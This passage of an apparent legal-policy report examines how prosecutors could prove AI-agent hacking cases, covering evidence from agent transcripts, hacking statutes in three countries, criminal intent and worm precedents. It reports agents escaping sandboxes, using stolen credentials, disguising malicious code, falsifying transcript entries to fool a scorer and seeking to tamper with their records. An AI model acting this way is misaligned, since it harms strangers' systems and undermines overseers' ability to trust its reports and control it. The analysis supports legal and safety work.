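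The investigators could not read all of this themselves in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

### What a defence lawyer would say

A defence lawyer would have many grounds to attack evidence sorted by an AI. In the METR and Redwood Research investigation, one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. When one of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators wrote that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6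 Sol had lied to them, although they noticed no specific case.

The wording of a question can also change the result. When the investigators had the model look for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, it found that at least 20% were. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A lawyer could ask which figure was right, and why the jury should hear only one.

These objections apply less to decoding. Once a model has worked out the key to an encoded message, an expert can decode the message with an ordinary program and get the same text. Deciding whether an event was a decoy, however, takes judgment, and a court cannot call the model as a witness to explain its decision.

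A prosecutor could avoid many of these problems by using AI to find the relevant records and then presenting the original records in court. A human expert could read the 40 most important log entries and testify about what they show. The defence would need the complete log, the version of the model used for the search and the instructions it was given, so that its own expert could look for anything the model had missed. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and they breach it even if they overlook the evidence in good faith.

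This approach works less well for claims about the whole body of evidence, such as the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack or the finding that none tried to alert a human. Nobody has read every transcript in full. To support such a claim, people would have to check a random sample of the model's decisions and report how often it was wrong.

### Falsified and incomplete transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries about what the agent had done. The agents appeared to be trying to deceive an automated scorer they believed would check their work, and the investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

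The real share may be higher than 7%, because the search missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence, and a more skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Investigators need not discard the other transcripts, or even the unaffected parts of those 96, but they should confirm any important action in a record that the agent could not edit, such as the victim's server logs. noze recommends that companies keep the record of an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot reach.

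The copy of the message board has a similar problem. OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages, but they could not rule it out. Many transcripts also lacked small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent activity. The investigators estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

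The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 160, they would date step 130 to about 10:30. They checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases. But an agent may take 40 minutes on one step and a few seconds on the next, so an individual estimate could be quite wrong. An error like that hardly affects a history of the attack, but it could decide a legal case that depended on whether an agent had copied a file before or after an employee saw a warning.

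### What written reasoning and reruns can prove

Investigators can check an agent's commands against the victim's logs, but they have no comparable way to check its reasons. Its written reasoning is still valuable, because METR (2025) found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so. Breaking into Hugging Face took days of planning, so the transcripts probably reveal most of the agents' plans.

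Motives are harder to establish. A model can act on something it never writes down, especially if the step is simple, and it can give a reason that had little effect on its choice. The three main accounts of the July attack also differ on why it happened. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI described looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

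The investigators' own data allow for both motives. An analysis agent labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both labels. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels in detail.

Agents' beliefs can also be wrong. Many of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but carried on because they thought a scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. If an agent writes that a website is open to the public, its transcript is reasonable evidence that it believed this but poor evidence that the website was open.

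One way to test an explanation is to rerun the agent with one thing changed, such as an instruction. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. Even with the model available, a rerun may turn out differently because a model usually chooses each word partly at random, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. The agents in July were also responding to each other's messages and to flaws that the companies have since fixed.

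If an agent breaks into a server in 2% of its runs, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that 20 reruns will show no break-in. Investigators would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few uneventful reruns therefore do little to show that the original act was a rare event. Frequent break-ins in the reruns would be more informative, because they would suggest that ordinary testing could have revealed the danger beforehand.

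### Getting the evidence into court

In an American federal court, the party offering a record must first authenticate it by giving the jury enough reason to find that it is what the party says it is. For a copied log file, a qualified person can certify in writing that the copy's hash matches the original's, so the technician does not have to testify. A similar certificate can cover records that a computer system produces automatically. OpenAI could probably authenticate its transcripts this way, including the 96 with false entries, because they are genuine records from its system. The dispute would be about their accuracy.

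The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question whoever made the statement. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or otherwise expresses. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay, because no person had asserted them. An agent's written reasoning would probably not be hearsay for the same reason. An engineer's message warning that a sandbox leaked is a person's statement, but the rules normally allow it as evidence against the engineer's employer if it concerned the engineer's job.

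An AI's output can be unreliable even when the hearsay rule does not exclude it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the hearsay rule suits AI badly because its remedy is cross-examination, and no one can cross-examine an AI process. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The committee considers AI output closer to expert testimony, which Rule 702 admits only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Rule 702 applies when a human expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party submits the output directly or through someone who only ran the AI.

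Courts in England trusted computer records too readily when they convicted hundreds of Post Office branch managers, largely on data from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the managers had little access to the information that could have shown the faults.

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap in the American rules. The version published for comment in August 2025, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Many commenters found that term too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already using such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

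In May 2026 the committee declined to move the proposal forward and revised it. The new draft covers only AI and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. In an agent case, the rule would probably apply to an AI's count of how many agents joined an attack, but probably not to a transcript offered to show which commands an agent ran, because the transcript is a record of events, not an expert's opinion.

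Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether Rule 707 was needed at all and to consider a draft rule on deepfakes. Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to ask whether a trial can properly test AI evidence when there is no expert to question.

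Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. For now, a prosecutor could try to present an AI's analysis of 1,300 transcripts through an employee who cannot explain how the model produced it, and the judge would have to decide whether the existing rules allow that.

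## Proving criminal intent when no person chose the act

A complete and reliable record of an agent's break-in proves only part of a hacking offence. The prosecutor must also show that some person or company had the required mental state. The main hacking laws of the United States, Britain and Australia mostly require that someone intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. Such intent or knowledge is hard to prove when nobody ordered the break-in.

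### Five levels of fault

Criminal law grades mental states by how much blame they carry. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, uses the levels in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced many American states: purpose (or intention), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability offences require no mental state at all. The table applies each level to the earlier example of a debt-collection agent that gets into a debtor's bank account.

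| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Acting in order to bring something about | The clerk tells the agent to get into the account |
| Knowledge | Being aware that something is so, or will happen in the ordinary course of events | The clerk only asks for the money, but sees that the agent is about to use a stolen password and lets it go on |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk | The manager knows the agent guessed a password last month, thinks it may do so again, and keeps it running |
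| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The manager never thinks about what an agent with banking tools might try |
| Strict liability | No mental state required | A law punishes any firm whose agent enters someone's account, however careful the firm was |

The strict-liability law in the last row is hypothetical, but strict-liability offences exist in other fields. For example, American courts can hold company officers strictly liable for minor offences under the food and drug laws, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

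Recklessness is easy to confuse with negligence, but under Australia's federal Criminal Code it requires awareness of the risk. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code, *5.4 Recklessness*, describes a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol and causes an explosion. The danger was obvious, but the motorist almost certainly wasn't thinking about it, and so was negligent at most. According to the guide, proof that a risk was well known, or that the defendant had met it before, is at best evidence of recklessness. The harm does not have to be more likely than not. In English law too, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and go ahead regardless, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *6. Recklessness in other jurisdictions*.

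### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA's basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information as a result. In GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the offence covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which includes almost every computer on the internet.

An agent that logs in to a stranger's server with a leaked password has no authorisation. An agent exceeds its authorised access if it uses a legitimate login to reach data it is not entitled to see. The debt-collection agent would do this if it used its email account to open the firm's personnel files.

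Prosecutors probably have little trouble proving "access". People always reach other computers through software, so prosecutors can argue that an engineer who runs an agent accesses whatever the agent accesses. Proving that the engineer did so intentionally is much harder.

Section 1030(a)(5) adds three offences for causing damage, which the law defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a file is damage, but reading one probably isn't.

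- Intentional damage, in paragraph (A), means knowingly transmitting a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The defendant need not have accessed the computer.
- Reckless damage, in paragraph (B), means intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.
- Damage and loss, in paragraph (C), means intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing both damage and loss. Loss includes the victim's costs of responding and restoring data. The defendant need not have foreseen either.

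Under paragraphs (B) and (C), the defendant need not have intended the damage, but must have intended the unauthorised access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court read an earlier version of the law the same way.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022, also limits when federal prosecutors may charge access without authorisation. They may do so only if nobody with the power to permit the access had permitted it, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised, and a prosecution would serve the department's goals. Defendants don't need to know the law. For example, a person who knows that a password belongs to a stranger who never agreed to share it knows the relevant facts.

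Prosecutors can prove this knowledge from technical barriers, even ones that failed, from messages telling the defendant to stay out, or from the defendant's own words and behaviour. In an agent case, the barriers and messages usually reach the agent. A login page that would have warned a human hacker appears only in a transcript that employees may never have read. A victim can give the developer notice for later visits by writing to it. The department treats access as unauthorised once the defendant receives and understands an unambiguous demand to stop.

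Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough for a charge of exceeding authorised access, so prosecutors have a weak case when an agent ignores a general ban on automated visitors. The department also declines to prosecute good-faith security research, meaning access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. A developer's hacking test differs from such research because its purpose is to measure the model, and an agent's escape from the test is not designed to avoid harming strangers.

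If the knowledge requirement is met, other parts of the policy favour prosecution. Under them, prosecutors should consider whether the case involves a new or expanding area of crime or a novel technique. But the policy is only internal guidance, so a defendant can't enforce it in court and a later administration could change it.

### Britain and Australia

Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer or data in mind, so a hacker who looks around without knowing what is there is still guilty. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that recklessness about authorisation is not enough.

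Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that may impair a computer, a program or data, even temporarily. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorised but need only be reckless about whether it will cause impairment. Section 3ZA applies the same rule to acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Both sections treat causing an act to be done as doing it, so a thief who sends an agent can't argue in defence that the agent performed the act.

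Australia's Criminal Code has a similar structure. Section 478.1 applies to a person who knowingly and intentionally causes unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it, according to a summary by the Parliament of Australia. Under section 477.2, which covers changes to data, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the change was unauthorised and that they were reckless about whether it would impair the data or access to it, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900* explains.

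Under Australia's unusually broad rule on causation, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). Adding data also counts as modifying it, so the test file that OpenAI's agent created on the Medicare server would count as a modification. Starting the agent probably contributed substantially to both the access and the creation of the file. But to be guilty, the staff who started it would also have had to know what it was doing, and OpenAI seems to have documented the intrusion only weeks later.

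The prison terms below are for a first offence. The terms for intentional and reckless damage under the CFAA apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year or damage to ten computers. Without such a harm, the maximum is one year. If intentional damage leads to a death, the sentence can be life.

| Offence | Mental state for the unauthorised access or act | Mental state for the damage | Maximum prison term |
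|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intention | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | No access needed | Intention | 10 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness | 5 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intention | None | 1 year |
| UK section 1 | Knowledge | No damage needed | 2 years |
| UK section 3 | Knowledge | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |
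| UK section 3ZA | Knowledge | Intention or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| Australia section 478.1 | Knowledge and intention | No damage needed | 2 years |
| Australia section 477.2 | Knowledge | Recklessness | 10 years |

### One break-in under all three laws

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer starts a test in which an agent has to break into a dummy server inside a sandbox. The agent finds a gap in the sandbox, reaches the internet, and uses a leaked password to enter the booking system of the dental practice from the earlier example. It copies a price list and deletes a day's appointments. Restoring them costs the practice $6,000. The engineer had no reason to expect any of this and hears about it the next morning.

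The engineer has committed none of the nine offences. The deleted appointments are damage and the $6,000 is loss, so the prosecution could prove everything in paragraph (C) of the CFAA except intentional access. Under section 1 of the British Act, the engineer made a computer perform a function and intended the agent to reach protected data, but only data on a dummy server that the company owned. The charges under sections 3 and 3ZA fail because the engineer didn't know about the unauthorised act. In Australia, the engineer probably contributed substantially to the break-in by starting the test, but didn't know about the break-in.

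If another agent had left the same sandbox in March and the engineer had read the report, starting a second test without repairing the gap could be reckless. The engineer would have been aware of the risk, and saving a few days' work would hardly justify it. But the prosecution would still fail on all nine offences. Recklessness about damage doesn't count at all under paragraph (A), and otherwise it counts only after the prosecution has proved an intended or known unauthorised act.

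An ignored alert could change the result, depending on its content. A warning of unusual network traffic adds only to the evidence of recklessness, but a message that the agent has logged in to a dental practice with a stolen password gives the engineer knowledge of the particular act. If the engineer then presses a button to let the agent continue, a prosecutor has a plausible case in all three countries for whatever the agent does next.

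If the engineer reads the message and does nothing, the case is less certain. Section 1 of the British Act requires knowledge when the person causes the computer to act, and the engineer started the agent before knowing. But courts sometimes punish people for failing to stop a danger they created. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and gone to sleep in another room. An English prosecutor could argue that an engineer who leaves a runaway agent running did much the same, although no court seems to have applied the rule to an agent.

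If OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June without understanding what the agents were doing, that decision looks more like recklessness or negligence than knowledge. A message showing that someone knew agents were using strangers' credentials would make the case much stronger.

Switching off safeguards is weaker evidence of criminal intent than it sounds. Developers routinely remove a model's refusals before testing its hacking ability, because otherwise the test would mostly measure its willingness to hack. Removing them shows that the engineer expected the agent to attack the dummy server. The risk to strangers depends mainly on the sandbox, so switching off its network controls to make the test run faster would be more incriminating.

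A wrongly configured network usually helps the defence. If the engineer sincerely believed that the sandbox had no internet connection, they did not consciously take a risk, and carelessly failing to check would be negligence. Anthropic's most serious incident is a harder case, because the staff did intend an attack, but on a fictional company that happened to share a real one's name. They didn't know the facts that made the access unauthorised, so the Justice Department's policy would rule out a charge. An engineer who deliberately gives an agent live internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its July test, can't use the defence that they believed the agent couldn't reach strangers.

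### Whether experience amounts to knowledge

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes American lawyers who disagree about how far the CFAA covers acts that no person chose. Leonard Bailey formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped develop the department's policy on good-faith research. He says he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute, and he doubts that an amendment would help because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

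The text of the law supports Bailey's view in the cases known so far, in which no human appears to have directed an agent to attack a real victim. But his view applies poorly when an employee sees an agent inside a stranger's system and tells it to continue, because a prosecutor could charge that employee under the CFAA as currently written.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they could do this. By the third or fourth incident, he says, a company can no longer claim ignorance. He accepts that applying the CFAA would be complicated.

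Kajunju is right that repetition makes ignorance less believable. Since OpenAI's announcement in July, every large developer has had notice that agents sometimes break out, but that is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular server. The Australian guide treats past experience only as evidence that a person was aware of a risk, and awareness of a risk is recklessness. The CFAA also requires intentional access, which is more than knowing that access might happen.

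This distinction is harder to maintain in very large tests. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a break-in and an engineer starts 50,000 runs. The engineer should expect about five break-ins, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the runs are independent. The engineer can therefore be almost certain that a stranger's server will be broken into, without knowing which agent will do it or whose server it will be. Under the Australian definition, a person knows of a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and British law doesn't require the intention to concern a particular computer. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the engineer had the required knowledge when starting the test.

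Courts would probably hesitate to find criminal intent just because a developer was nearly certain that one of its many tests would eventually cause harm. A builder who puts up enough bridges can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, yet nobody charges the builder with murder. Building a bridge is useful, the risk from each day's work is small, and the builder tries to prevent accidents. A developer could say the same of its tests, but less convincingly if it had left a known gap in the sandbox open. Prosecutors would also need good figures on how often agents escape. An engineer who has seen one earlier escape can't tell whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in ten million.

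At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face hack, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm argued that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The comparison is accurate as a description of the conduct, because agents used stolen credentials and some wrote that the attack was outside their tasks.

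However, substituting human hackers for the agents adds a mind that the law recognises, which is what prosecutors lack. Ohm's comparison shows that the victim suffers the same intrusion whether people or agents carry it out, and that a company may face less criminal risk when it gives a job to agents instead of people. It does not identify a person at OpenAI who knew what the agents were doing. Even with human hackers, a prosecutor would have to connect the company to their acts under the rules on company liability.

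### Deliberately not finding out

A company could try to avoid knowing what its agents do by never reading their transcripts. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this by treating a deliberate effort to avoid knowing a fact as equivalent to knowing it. The US Supreme Court described the test in 2011 in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case that drew on criminal law. Defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

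Suppose the monitoring system keeps listing unfamiliar addresses outside the company. The engineer suspects that agents are breaking into other people's servers and switches off the reports to avoid dealing with them. That fits both parts of the test. An engineer who never opens the reports because there are 10,000 of them a day is probably just careless.

Gervais and Nay would go further and let courts infer knowledge or awareness when a company declines to run available tests of how its system behaves under stress. In their own experiments, agents that met obstacles almost always tried another method instead of repeating the failed one. They argue that such evidence makes it harder for companies to claim surprise. Their argument is reasonable for recklessness, but it stretches the Supreme Court's standard for knowledge, since a company that doesn't test has not necessarily taken a deliberate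 step to avoid the answer.

Wilful blindness also depends on timing. When the engineer starts the agent, the break-in hasn't happened yet, so the engineer can't be avoiding knowledge of it. The engineer can be wilfully blind to a hole in the sandbox, but that establishes only knowledge of a danger. The doctrine helps prosecutors more once the agent is in a stranger's system and the engineer refuses to look.

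### Innocent agency and Hallevy's model

A person can commit a crime through someone who doesn't know about the crime. If a poisoner hands a nurse a deadly drug labelled as medicine, the law treats the poisoner as the killer and the nurse as an innocent agent. The rule fits a thief who sends an AI agent to steal from a payroll system. It would also fit a manager who asks an AI agent for a rival's secret price list and adds that the method doesn't matter, if a jury concludes the manager meant the agent to steal it.

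English courts have sometimes declined to hold people liable for obtaining data through others. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers had an operator look up information on the national police computer for their private use, without telling the operator why. The court held that the officers had not committed the section 1 offence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the House of Lords later explained that the operator had permission to answer such requests, so nobody had exceeded their authority. An AI agent in a stranger's server has no such permission, so a thief who sent it there would gain little from citing the case.

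Innocent agency fits badly when nobody intended the crime, because it combines one party's act with another's guilty mind. In the poisoning case, the nurse carries out the act that the poisoner intended. In the dental practice case, the AI agent carried out the act, but nobody had a guilty mind. Even if the engineer were treated as the direct author of the break-in, the prosecution would still have no proof of intention.

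In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) makes the same distinction between violations committed with AI and those committed by AI. Scholars call a violation by AI a "hard AI crime" if nobody can trace responsibility for it to a person's wrongful act. Some have suggested punishing the AI itself in such cases, but Coco agrees with most scholars that responsibility should stay with humans.

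In 2010, the Israeli criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed another way to hold people liable for offences committed by AI systems. His "natural and probable consequence" model covers programmers and users who work closely with an AI system but did not plan its offence. They would be liable if they should have foreseen the offence as a natural and probable consequence of their conduct.

Under Hallevy's model, someone who was merely careless can be guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough. But someone who was already using the AI to commit a crime is liable for any further crime the AI commits, as if they had intended it. If a thief sends an agent to copy a company's customer list and the agent also wipes the backups, the thief could be guilty of that too.

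The model adds little to the case against the engineer, who was running a lawful test, because none of the nine hacking offences punishes negligence. It makes a difference for the thief, but critics object to convicting people of intentional crimes merely because they should have foreseen them. The Model Penal Code omits the American doctrine. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abolished a related rule for criminals who act together, holding that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. Agents also make "natural and probable" harder to apply, because people can easily foresee that a capable agent will break some rule but would find it very hard to foresee that it will delete a dental practice's appointments.

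### The responsibility gap and the case for leaving it open

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the resulting problem a responsibility gap. According to the summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), he argued that manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but are hard to hold responsible for learning machines because they cannot foresee everything the machines will do. He concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

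The gap extends beyond hacking. In the Mondaq article's hypothetical, a struggling hospital uses an agent to bill the government and tells it to maximise income within the law. After several months, the agent starts choosing false codes that raise the payments. Health care fraud requires a person to act knowingly and wilfully, and no person did. In *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that an agent's autonomy can shield the people behind it.

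Criminal intent is even harder to prove when the work is divided among teams. One team may train the model, another build the sandbox, and a third monitor the alarms. Each team may know something that would have worried the others, without any one person knowing enough to be guilty.

But the gap is narrower where an agent causes physical harm. If the agent had shut down a hospital's equipment and killed a patient, prosecutors could consider manslaughter, which in many places requires only recklessness or gross negligence. The engineer who ignored the March report would then be at real risk of conviction, but probably wouldn't be convicted for the same decision if the agent had only deleted appointments.

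Gervais and Nay want criminal courts to focus on the decision to deploy. A company that releases a powerful system in a dangerous field without adequate safeguards, knowing it may behave unpredictably, could be reckless even if no one foresaw the particular harm. This has the advantage of judging people on a choice they made. Under current hacking laws, however, it works only for offences for which recklessness is enough, and unauthorised access isn't one of them.

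Others may reply that some of these harms are accidents and that criminal law should leave them alone. Gervais and Nay themselves warn that stretching mental states too far could damage the credibility of criminal law. Luck is another reason for restraint. Two engineers could run the same test with the same hidden fault, and only one engineer's agent might come across a leaked password. Imprisoning that engineer would punish bad luck and might deter others from reporting their own mistakes.

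This reply is strongest when a fault was hidden and the people involved had taken reasonable care. It is weaker when a company keeps repeating a test after agents have escaped from it, because the company gains from continuing while strangers suffer the harm. Calling that harm an accident would reduce the pressure on the company to repair the sandbox. Civil courts can apply some of that pressure instead, particularly in California, where since January 2026 a defendant can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

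## What cases about worms, trading programs and driverless cars decided

No court seems to have ruled yet on a break-in that an AI agent carried out without orders, so lawyers have to reason from older cases in which software caused harm. The most obvious comparison is the Morris worm of 1988. On 3 August 2026 Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how its agents' attack differed from the worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". On the same day Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish asked in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) whether a company can be liable under that law when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

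### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak security was on computer networks by exploiting flaws he had discovered. His worm could enter a computer through a flaw in an email program, a flaw in a program that looked up information about users, or a feature that let trusted users in without a password. It could also get in by guessing passwords at high speed.

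Morris did not want anyone to notice the worm, so he designed it to use little computing time, to disappear when someone shut the computer down, and to check whether a computer already had a copy before adding another. Because programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely report that they had a copy, Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received such a report.

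The one-in-seven rule caused the disaster. If the worm contacted an infected computer 70 times in a day, that computer would pick up about ten extra copies, each of which would contact other computers. Morris had badly underestimated how often these contacts would happen. Shutting a computer down would have cleared the worm from it, but people typically did that only once every week or two, and by then many computers had slowed to a halt or crashed.

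Robert Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. When he realised how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm hit universities, military sites and medical research facilities, among others. The estimated cost at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

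Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 version of the CFAA, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000 in a year. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the whole offence, so the government also had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers. A committee of the House of Representatives had given this some support by describing the offence as "malicious damage". The court relied instead on how the wording had changed. In 1984 Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. Congress had also explained that it wanted to protect people who got into someone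 else's files by mistake, which is a concern about access. The court concluded that the government had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not the damage.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were all on the network. The court rejected this too, because he had not used the email program to send email and had designed the worm to spread to computers on which he had no account.

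The Morris judgment helps a prosecutor in an agent case when the damage is worse than anyone expected, but it is much less useful on the question of access. Morris wrote a program to enter strangers' computers and then released it, so he could hardly deny that he meant it to get in. Schneier's comparison is misleading here because the worm did not escape. The case would be closer to OpenAI's if Morris had been testing the worm on a few disconnected computers and someone had let it out by plugging in the wrong cable. The government would then have had to prove that he intended the access, and it would probably have failed.

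Courts have rarely had to decide whether a defendant meant to access a computer without authorisation. The law professor Orin Kerr (2003) observed that most laws against unauthorised access require a guilty state of mind about both the access and the lack of authorisation, but that defendants had disputed their state of mind only when the offence also required damage. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), for example, the defendant argued unsuccessfully that she had not meant to damage a bank's files. A human hacker gains little by claiming to have entered a computer by accident, but an AI developer would probably rely mainly on the defence that the access was accidental.

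### How Congress rewrote the damage offence

In 1994 Congress changed the offence so that it no longer required unauthorised access and depended instead on the defendant's attitude to the damage. This let prosecutors charge insiders who planted destructive code in systems they were allowed to use, but it also meant that a hacker who broke in and carelessly caused damage was no longer guilty of this offence. In 1996 Congress combined the two approaches.

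| Damage | 1986, outsiders | 1986, authorised users | 1994, everyone | 1996, outsiders | 1996, authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Felony | No crime | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| Reckless | Felony | No crime | Misdemeanour | Felony | No crime |
| Negligent | Felony | No crime | No crime | Misdemeanour | No crime |

The three damage offences in today's CFAA are based on the 1996 version. Morris would still be guilty under them, because he accessed the computers intentionally. Prosecutors might even prove that he was reckless about the damage, since he had clearly thought about what too many copies of the worm would do to a computer.

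The 1994 version came closest to covering an unsupervised agent. It applied to a person who knowingly sent a program or command and recklessly caused damage, even if they didn't mean to break in. The engineer in the earlier example restarts a test after reading that an agent has left the sandbox. If the next agent deleted a dental practice's appointments, the engineer might have faced a misdemeanour charge under this version. A defence lawyer would have argued that the engineer sent commands only to the company's own computers.

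One objection to the 1994 version of the American law was that it might criminalise someone who copied a file from a floppy disk without first scanning it for viruses. Any attempt to revive that version would face a similar objection. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether Britain should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. American law had a similar recklessness offence for two years, and Congress found it both too broad for ordinary users and too lenient on hackers.

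### ILOVEYOU, Blaster, Sasser and Mirai

In most later cases about self-spreading programs, as in *Morris*, the makers meant their programs to enter other people's computers, though they often misjudged how far the programs would spread.

| Program | What it did | What its maker wanted | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | Overwrote files, stole passwords and emailed itself to victims' contacts | Free internet access with stolen passwords | Theft and misuse of access devices | Prosecutors dismissed the charges |
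| Blaster variant (2003) | Infected more than 48,000 computers and used them to attack a Microsoft website | Control of the infected computers and an attack on Microsoft | Intentional damage under the CFAA | 18 months in prison |
| Sasser (2004) | Made up to 18 million Windows computers shut down and restart repeatedly | Reportedly to outdo rival worms | Mainly computer sabotage and data manipulation under German law | 21 months, suspended |
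| Mirai (2016) | Took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders to flood websites with traffic | Powerful attacks, and money from renting the network out | Conspiracy to violate the CFAA | Five years' probation for each of three makers |

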